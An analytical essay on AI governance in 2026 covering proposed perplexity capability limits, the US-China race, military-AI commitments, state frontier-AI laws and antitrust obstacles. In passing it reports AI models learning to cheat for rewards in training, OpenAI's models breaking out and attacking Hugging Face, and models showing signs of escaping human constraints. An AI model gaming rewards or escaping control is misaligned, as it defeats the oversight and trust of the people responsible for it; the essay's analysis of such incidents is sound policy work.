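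On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree among themselves on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability. No company would pass the limit without showing adequate safeguards, and the limit would then rise in stages. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's suggested measure, which came from Pachocki, was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

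Suppose that a model reads a text of N words and, before seeing each one, estimates how likely every possible word is to come next. If it gave the words that turned out to be correct the probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on up to q_N, its perplexity is

(q₁ × q₂ × … × q_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight words. If it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. For example, companies could agree that no company will go below 5 until outsiders have approved its safeguards.

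A limit like this is clear enough to serve as a norm because it's a single number that an embedded evaluator could measure on texts the company had never seen. "Adequate safeguards" would still be vague, but everyone would know when a company had to show that it had them.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but objected that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

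A company could cheat by making a model's predictions less confident without changing which word it ranks as most likely. The model would be as capable as before, but its perplexity would rise, so it would appear further from the limit.

The more serious objection is that reinforcement learning can make a model much better at a task such as hacking without making it better at predicting text. A company that had reached the limit could stop improving its pretraining and put its computing power into reinforcement learning. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both named their reinforcement learning environments as a source of the summer's misbehaviour, because models in training can learn to collect rewards by cheating. A badly chosen limit could lead companies to do more of the training that helped cause the misbehaviour.

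A broader set of tests would be harder to get around but would give the companies more to argue about. By 5 December they had a proposal and an offer to collaborate, but they had not agreed on a limit.

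## Can norms restrain rival governments from racing on AI?

Even if the American companies agreed on a capability limit, Chinese developers could ignore it. Berkowitz wrote in September 2026 that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart, and that Sacks and other influential figures in American technology thought a slowdown would simply let China catch up. A cautious government therefore faces much the same problem as a cautious company, with national security at stake as well as profit.

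### How much time does the American lead buy?

Amodei accepts much of this argument. He wrote in his September essay that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China, allows. He warned, in a passage that Berkowitz quotes, that if they slowed any further, Chinese projects would "pull ahead, creating significant national security risk".

The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Suppose the lead is seven months and both countries advance at the same speed. If American companies slow to half speed and China doesn't slow down, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after 14 months, when the Americans are seven months behind where they would have been. If they slow only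 to three-quarters speed, the lead lasts 28 months, but the total delay is still seven months. On these assumptions, the delay by the time China catches up equals the original lead, however much the Americans slow down.

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, so seven months isn't enough. This helps explain why he wants to slow down while "holding the line on export controls", which keep the best chips out of China. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that democracies had a substantial lead in computing power but that Chinese developers' models were "not far behind" in intelligence. According to the technology site The Decoder, Anthropic thinks the lead could reach 12 to 24 months if the American government closed the loopholes in its chip controls and cracked down on distillation (training a model on the outputs of someone else's). Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of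 collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It would profit from stopping them, so it has a financial interest in how it describes the threat.

If Chinese companies do learn from American models, though, a slower American frontier would leave them less to copy. The newsletter article *America First* asks whether the United States could slow down alone, on the grounds that no other country can produce a frontier model. Let L be the lead in months, and suppose that for every month of progress the United States gives up, China loses k months. The lead then shrinks more slowly, and the total delay is

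L / (1 − k)

With a seven-month lead and a k of 0.5, the delay doubles to 14 months. Nobody has measured k. It would be low if Chinese companies mostly no longer need American models, and their published research suggests that they can do a great deal on their own.

It is also unclear how bad losing the lead would be. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities the lead is in and how a marginal advantage in models would lead to military domination. He points out that manufacturing, energy and alliances also determine which country is stronger. If he is right, the United States could safely slow down by somewhat more than its lead. Amodei's best answer is that AI is starting to build its successors, so whoever is slightly ahead at a critical moment might end up far ahead.

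### Would slowing first help?

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to buy time and partly to signal seriousness to China, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

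A joint slowdown raises k in the formula because China holds back in response, as well as for lack of models to copy. With a seven-month lead, Amodei's extra one to two years would need a k of roughly 0.4 to 0.7. A five-year delay would need about 0.88, so China would have to match nearly nine-tenths of the American slowdown. That is hard to imagine without an agreement. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he also wants the United States to seek coordination with China.

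The case for going first depends on whether Chinese officials would believe the signal. A signal is convincing if an insincere sender wouldn't send it, and the slowdowns so far have required little sacrifice. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Chinese officials also can't check that the delay happened. They could see from satellite pictures whether Americans had stopped building data centres, but stopping would be a much bigger sacrifice, and no American government has shown any interest in it.

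The United States has sent mixed signals at best. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new curbs among the threats to the two countries' détente. Chip controls lengthen the American lead, which gives the United States more room to slow down. But they also make an American offer of mutual restraint look like a plan to stay ahead, which is how the Soviet government saw the Baruch Plan.

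### What governments have promised so far

Most of the existing norms between governments concern how armed forces use AI, and none limits how fast anyone develops it:

| | What it asks | Who accepted it | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political declaration on military AI, 2023 | Legal reviews, senior oversight, testing, and a way to switch systems off | Nearly 60 states, but not China or Russia | Published policies, but hardly any practice |
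| Statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use them | The United States and China | Almost nothing |
| AI summit declarations, 2023–26 | Cooperation on AI's risks and benefits | Varies from summit to summit | Little, because they are so vague |
| AI incident channel, September 2026 | Communication about AI incidents | The United States and China | Silence after an incident that others notice |
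| Understanding on military action, November 2026 | A human involved in any major operation | The United States and China, by the American account | Almost nothing |

The American government drafted the 2023 declaration, which is explicitly not legally binding. Much of it resembles rules the Pentagon already had, so in Downs and colleagues' terms it was a shallow commitment for its main sponsor. The first version, in February 2023, also asked states to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. The version that states endorsed that November left this out.

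In 2022, the United States, Britain and France jointly promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024, an American official publicly asked China and Russia to do the same. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments published the commitment. This is a modest success for asking in public, though Russia has not made the same commitment.

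It is harder to argue that the nuclear statement restrains anyone. No leader is known to have wanted to hand this decision to a machine, so neither side gave anything up. The statement also covers only the final decision. A president who has ten minutes to respond to a warning produced by AI, and who chooses from a list of targets drawn up by AI, is still formally in control. Launch procedures are also among a state's most closely guarded secrets, so a breach would probably be discovered only through a spy or a defector.

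International AI summits have brought more countries into agreement, but on weaker commitments. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, accepted that AI could do serious and even catastrophic harm. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the declaration, while the United States and Britain refused. A year later in New Delhi, the United States and China signed a broad, voluntary declaration. But that same month, only 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on military AI in Spain endorsed its principles, and the United States and China did not.

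The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI governance in 2025, both restricted to non-military uses. Late that year, the United States and Russia voted against a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, although the US had already accepted its central idea. So far there has been no cascade of governments adopting such norms. Governments join or stay out as their leaders change, and they seem to lose nothing by staying out.

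### A hotline, and a refusal

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the official Chinese list of results. The seventh is a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House used nearly the same wording, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), but called the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers.

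Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, wants the American and Chinese governments to be able to alert each other quickly if one of their own models is involved in a serious incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that neither government has said who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it isn't clear which incidents would count. If another company's models broke out as OpenAI's did in July, the American government could keep quiet without breaking any public promise.

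A communication channel between governments also works only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart.

Trump agreed to the hotline, but he said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Within days of the summit he had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, as The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported, and was promoting the voluntary accord with American companies instead. Bessent still expected the two governments to share good practices for testing models before release. But on 19 November, at a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders in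 Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global regulation of AI while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The next day Bessent announced what sounded like a larger step. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", AsiaOne reports. The Chinese account, in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, says Xi asked for AI to remain under human control but doesn't mention any agreement on military operations. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

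The missing Chinese confirmation matters a good deal because the norm rests on reputation. After Lima, an American official could have accused China of breaking a promise that China itself had published, but now a Chinese official could reply that Xi had agreed only to a general principle. Nor has anyone defined a "major" operation or said whether a commander who approves a thousand strikes at once is "involved" in each.

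### What would show that China means it?

Chinese officials have lately sounded more worried than American ones. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, the economic planning agency said on 3 November that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

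Party officials learn from Qiushi what they may say and should think about, so the essay could make it easier for Chinese engineers and regulators to raise such worries. That would be useful even if the leadership has other motives, which it probably does because China is behind in AI. A slowdown by everyone would hurt the leading country most, and the Soviet Union likewise campaigned against the bomb while it was behind in the arms race. Xi's calls for coordination are therefore weaker evidence of restraint than the same calls from an American president would be.

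Actions would be more convincing than the essay. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required companies to put public chatbots through a security assessment, which has largely covered politically forbidden content. The new standards would mean more if they set thresholds for dangerous abilities and covered models that a company uses only internally. A regulator holding back a model that a Chinese company wanted to release would be even stronger evidence. DeepSeek and its competitors could also stop releasing the weights of models that fail such tests, and anyone could verify this because the weights would no longer be available to download. If the standards are published and the companies carry on as before, the essay would not be evidence of restraint.

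A Chinese official could set similar tests for the United States, which so far has voluntary pauses, an accord that doesn't limit the speed of AI development, and a president who won't slow it down.

### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Governments have discussed them for 13 years under a UN convention on inhumane weapons, which works by consensus, so any member can hold up a decision. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to start developing rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text, but governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

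The convention succeeded in 1995, when its members banned lasers designed to blind people before any army depended on them. Autonomous weapons are harder to ban because armies already want them badly. In Ukraine both sides jam the radio links between drones and their operators, so a drone that can finish its attack alone has an advantage. A ban would require states to give up more of these weapons the longer the talks take.

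A breach would also be difficult to prove. A drone that needs a human's approval can look the same as one that doesn't, and an army could remove the requirement with a software update just before a war. Investigators might find a chip capable of running an autonomous weapon in the wreckage, but they couldn't determine from it whether a human had approved the strike. A ban on a physical type of weapon, such as very small drones built to hunt people in swarms, would be easier to monitor. A ban on all autonomous weapons that target people would also be easier to monitor, since the victims would be evidence, although an attacker could still claim that a human had chosen them.

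### Which promises could rivals keep?

Incident notification looks like the most feasible norm. Neither government wants to mistake the other's runaway model for a deliberate attack, and a warning reveals little, though it may be embarrassing. Nuclear accidents offer an encouraging precedent. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until after instruments at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted a convention requiring early notice of accidents whose effects could cross a border. AI incidents that spread through the internet would leave traces on other people's computers, so a government that hid one would risk exposure. It could safely conceal a model's misbehavior inside a closed laboratory, although the other side might learn most from those near misses.

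For this norm to work, the two governments would have to define what counts as a violation. They could start with any case of a model getting into an outside system without authorisation, because both would recognise it and the victim could confirm it. Victims could also count the breaches under the 2015 agreement on commercial hacking, but that agreement was backed by the threat of sanctions.

Bans on narrow uses of AI are feasible when the banned use is unattractive to governments. Giving AI control of nuclear weapons is unattractive, so the promise to keep humans in control may hold even though either side could break it undetected. Repeating the promise and persuading Russia to join could still be worthwhile, because this would give officers in each country an argument against gradual automation. Trump, Xi and Putin have somewhere to raise it, since Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin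 announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) reports that they reached agreements on nuclear risks in Shenzhen. A norm against autonomous weapons in general does not meet the condition, because governments find such weapons attractive.

Limits on self-improving AI would do the most to slow the race, but they are the hardest for a rival to verify. Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and prefers a cap on the computing power that companies spend on research. A rival could estimate a country's total computing power by using satellites to find its large data centres. But to check either limit, it would also need to know whether the chips are serving customers or training a new model, which satellites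 can't show. The advantage from cheating would also grow over time because, as Gan argues, the later a country breaks a pause, the less time it needs to pull away from its rivals.

Rival governments once solved a similar problem. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors outside an American one in Utah, for 13 years. They were in effect embedded evaluators, but they only had to watch the gates and measure what came out, because a missile is too big to hide in a car. A model's weights can be sent out over a cable or stay in the building, so AI inspectors would have to see inside, among the secrets each government most wants to keep from the other. The treaty also gave the missile inspectors a right to be there. Neither of today's rival governments has offered such a right for AI, and without it,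 each would have to take the other's word.

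## Do voluntary norms lead to binding law or delay it?

Unlike inspectors under missile treaties, evaluators at AI companies have no legal right of access, and people disagree about whether voluntary norms make such a right more likely. Some expect legislators to turn norms into law, because companies that follow them show that they are feasible and make those that refuse stand out. Others suspect that companies offer norms to avoid legislation and lose interest in them once the pressure has passed.

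The same document can be read as a step towards binding law or as a way to delay it. In November 2026 Amodei set out principles for AI legislation and listed what Anthropic was already doing towards them, which looks like a draft of law. But after Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) had questioned in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race it proposed to slow.

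### How company policies became state law

California's legislature passed a strict AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. On 29 September 2025 he signed a milder one, SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as the first American law on frontier AI safety. In the law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as good practice, but that some didn't report consistently enough. This is close to what the hopeful view predicts, since the companies with frameworks had shown what was feasible and the laggards gave legislators a reason to act. Williams and Freund count the frameworks as a foundation for New York's law and the European Union's as well.

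On 1 January 2026, California turned voluntary frameworks into a legal requirement for any developer with a frontier model and more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each developer must publish a framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can sue if it breaks its own framework. The law also introduced a duty to explain important changes within 30 days, a ban on misleading the public about compliance, and protection for safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities.

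New York and Illinois then built on California's law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but frameworks and audits from 2028 |
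| Time to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Main addition | A legal duty to follow one's own framework | Registration with a new state office | A yearly independent audit |

The Illinois audit addresses a weakness shared by the voluntary frameworks, under which each company judged itself. The auditor may have no financial interest in the company, sees unredacted documents, and is paid regardless of the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the bill passed the Illinois House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, so the idea had become almost uncontroversial. But the auditor checks whether a company has complied with the law,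 which largely means whether it has followed a framework it wrote itself, so a company with a weak framework could still pass.

Legislators also softened the rules. An analysis for the California Legislature records that SB 53's maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million, and that risk assessments of models in internal use became confidential. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York originally allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, then cut them to roughly California's level. Baronchelli warned that institutions tend to copy the earliest rule, and two states have copied one that its drafters had already weakened.

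A $1 million fine would equal about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its latest quarterly rate, too little to deter a rushed release worth billions. The laws could still increase the reputational damage from a breach by making it easier to discover and giving critics an official finding to cite. But California keeps incident reports out of the public record and will publish only anonymised totals, so customers and recruits may never learn which company had the incident. The state also defines critical incidents narrowly. A loss of control generally counts only if it kills or injures someone, so OpenAI probably wouldn't have had to report its models' attack on Hugging Face.

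Making a promise binding also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop about eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. It gave other reasons, and nothing suggests that it acted out of fear of a $1 million fine. But Williams and Freund mention that Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for its legal duties. California may therefore be unable to fine it for breaking the better-known promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

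The state laws may not last. In late 2025 a federal executive order directed agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

### Could a court enforce a norm?

A norm can gain legal force without legislation. Under American negligence law, people who carelessly harm others must pay for the damage, and courts judge carelessness partly by industry custom. Suppose most frontier companies test a model's hacking ability before release. If one company skips the test and its model shuts down a hospital's computers, the hospital's lawyers can use the other companies' practice as evidence of carelessness. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Catastrophic Liability* that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force in this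 way.

A company can't necessarily defend itself by showing that its rivals were just as careless. In 1932, an American court held that a tugboat should have carried a working radio receiver, although most tugs didn't. The radio would have cost little compared with the cargo that was lost without it. Suppose a safety test costs $5 million and would cut the chance of a $10 billion accident by one in a thousand. The test would save $10 million on average, so by the same reasoning a company would find it hard to justify skipping it, even if nobody else in the industry ran it.

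Negligence law can reward careful companies too. Kierans and colleagues cite research on nuclear operators in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good safety records can reduce liability and make insurance easier to get.

This route has serious limits for frontier AI. A court can award damages only after someone has been harmed, so a company that takes a reckless risk and gets lucky pays nothing. The victim has to show that the missing precaution caused the harm, and the company holds most of the evidence. A lawsuit can take years, while the leading companies are only months apart. No company can pay more than it owns, so the threat of damages stops growing when accidents become catastrophic. Lawyers may also advise companies to keep internal standards vague, because plaintiffs can use a broken written rule as evidence.

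### Restraint as a way to avoid a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models the suspicion that companies regulate themselves to avoid binding law. In the model, citizens can win a law by campaigning, but organising is expensive. Companies move first, and can restrain themselves just enough that a campaign is no longer worthwhile.

Suppose a law would be worth 10 to the public and campaigning for it would cost 4. The public would gain 6 from campaigning, so companies can prevent the law by offering voluntary restraint worth 6. If organising becomes easier and the campaign costs 1, they have to offer 9. A stronger threat of law therefore produces more voluntary restraint, until companies find it cheaper to accept the law. Maxwell and colleagues found some support for this in American data on toxic chemicals, which showed that emissions fell more where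 conservation groups had more members.

Restraint of this kind isn't necessarily bad for the public. In the example, the public ends up with 6 either way, and the companies avoid a stricter rule and the expense of fighting it. But the model assumes that restraint lasts, which is reasonable for a factory that has already paid for cleaner equipment. An AI company, by contrast, can withdraw a promise by editing a web page. If it does so after the campaigners have disbanded, they have to pay the 4 again.

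Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy fits this pattern well. The company cited a political climate hostile to regulation, which is when the model predicts that companies will offer less. But Anthropic's argument that stopping alone would achieve little would also explain why it offered less, so we can't tell from the rewrite which explanation is right.

### Do repeated promises wear norms out?

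Floridi, in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, argues that unenforced declarations also weaken one another. He compares them to money, which loses value when a central bank prints more of it without any increase in production. If governments keep announcing historic cooperation on AI without acting, each announcement changes less behaviour. In Aesop's fable, the villagers ignore the boy because he lied about the wolf. Floridi thinks the danger from AI is real, but that companies and officials have learned that no action follows the warnings. The public may instead assume that all this activity means someone is in charge, which takes pressure off legislators.

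Floridi doesn't object to all non-binding rules. Europe's data protection law grew out of decades of them. He suggests four signs that a declaration is a step towards law:

- it has an expiry date or a scheduled review;
- it is explicitly preparation for a binding rule, with a timetable;
- it gives specific duties to identifiable actors;
- it requires some monitoring or reporting.

He finds the AI summit declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi badly lacking in these.

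Floridi's argument is mainly philosophical. The research he cites on ignored warnings concerns things like tornado alerts, and he doesn't measure whether AI companies take each new declaration less seriously. He says he would be proved wrong by evidence that successive declarations had made binding agreements more likely. The American state laws are a partial counterexample. Floridi counts the Seoul summit's statement as a substitute for law, but many companies promised at Seoul to publish the frameworks that California later made compulsory. His claim holds up better between governments, where no binding limit on frontier AI has followed.

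The White House accord is a mixed case by Floridi's signs. It gives named companies specific duties, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that a White House body called the SI Force has given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. But Trump has rejected calls for regulation, so the accord could just as easily replace a law as lead to one.

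### When agreeing to slow down may be illegal

Existing law can also obstruct a norm. On 18 September 2026, six days after the leaders of four rival companies endorsed a slower pace, four subscribers to their chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, named in the suit as SpaceXAI. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their claims that the companies had made an illegal agreement and that slower progress would reduce the value of a paid subscription. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint traces the coordination to the July staff statement.

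American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, but it lets each one decide independently to slow down, even if they all do so after reading the same essay. The plaintiffs accept this and object only to a collective decision. So the case may depend on whether four public statements in one day amount to an agreement. None of the statements committed a company to a particular speed, which should help the defence. A good motive might not help, because in 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional code that stopped engineers from competing on price, rejecting their argument that such competition would endanger the public.

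Antitrust law complicates pacing. Rivals hold back only if they trust one another to do the same, so a norm should work better if they define the limit precisely and check that everyone observes it. But doing so also makes the norm look more like an agreement. A vague norm is legally safer but restrains less. Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies even from joint safety tests and sharing information about risks.

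Amodei had foreseen the problem, and in his September essay he asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman's reply that OpenAI needn't wait for a waiver is compatible with this request, because a company can admit evaluators or delay a model by itself but needs other companies to agree to a common speed limit.

For *AI & Antitrust* in November 2026, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, consulted a panel of antitrust specialists. Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. In the Chamber's *The Prompt*, several experts also wanted regulators to restore "safe harbours", descriptions of cooperation between competitors that they would normally leave alone. CEI, a free-market research group that wants guidance specifically on AI safety, notes that the previous administration withdrew the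 general guidelines on such cooperation without replacing them.

Guidance would be quicker than an act of Congress and harder to abuse as cover for a cartel. But it describes only what the regulators will do. Private customers could still sue, as these four have, and a court wouldn't have to follow the guidance. Congress could solve the problem more completely by setting the limit itself, since companies can obey the same law without making an agreement with each other.

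### What the threat of law has achieved

In mid-September 2026, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the floor of the House, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. By 4 December Congress still hadn't passed a frontier AI law, but Hashim and colleagues counted three serious proposals. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws:

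- **FRONTIER Act.** This is the least prescriptive bill, with no binding federal safety standards. The original version, from July, aimed to avoid a patchwork of state regulations.
- **MONITOR Act.** Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **SAFE AI Act.** Government evaluators would work inside the companies, and developers would be liable for unintended things their models do to others. The regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grow. It is still a discussion draft, and the only one of the three with a Republican backer.

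The SAFE AI Act takes up embedded evaluators and pacing, which Amodei had proposed as voluntary steps in September. This is some evidence that voluntary norms lead to binding law. But most of the Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, so even if Congress passed it in March 2027, they would apply only from September 2028. Until then, companies would have to restrain themselves, though an emergency power to halt dangerous work would already be in force.

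There is also evidence for the suspicious view that voluntary norms delay binding law. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act in September, when senators from both parties were pressing for a vote on a different AI bill. A company that expects some law has good reason to support a mild one. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed creating a body to test models before release, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, to which American brokers must belong. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour alone. Among other things, someone has to require companies to fix the faults that testers find. The brokers' regulator can fine its members or bar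 them from the business, and an AI body without such powers would be another voluntary commitment.

The threat of law probably did more to bring about the companies' promises than their pauses, as the timing of the 2026 pauses suggested. Anthropic's delay in November is the most likely exception, because it followed an election that raised the chance of strong legislation.

This restraint is no longer entirely voluntary, since the law now requires the largest developers to publish a framework. California could perhaps have fined OpenAI if it hadn't held back Astra under its framework in August, but a fine of at most $1 million doesn't explain why a company would delay its most advanced model. Reputation and fear of an accident are likelier reasons. No law required OpenAI's two-week pause or Anthropic's six-week delay, though Anthropic chose its delay while Congress was considering whether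 to make such decisions for it. If Congress lost interest and the companies kept pausing anyway, that would be much stronger evidence that norms can restrain them without the prospect of a law.
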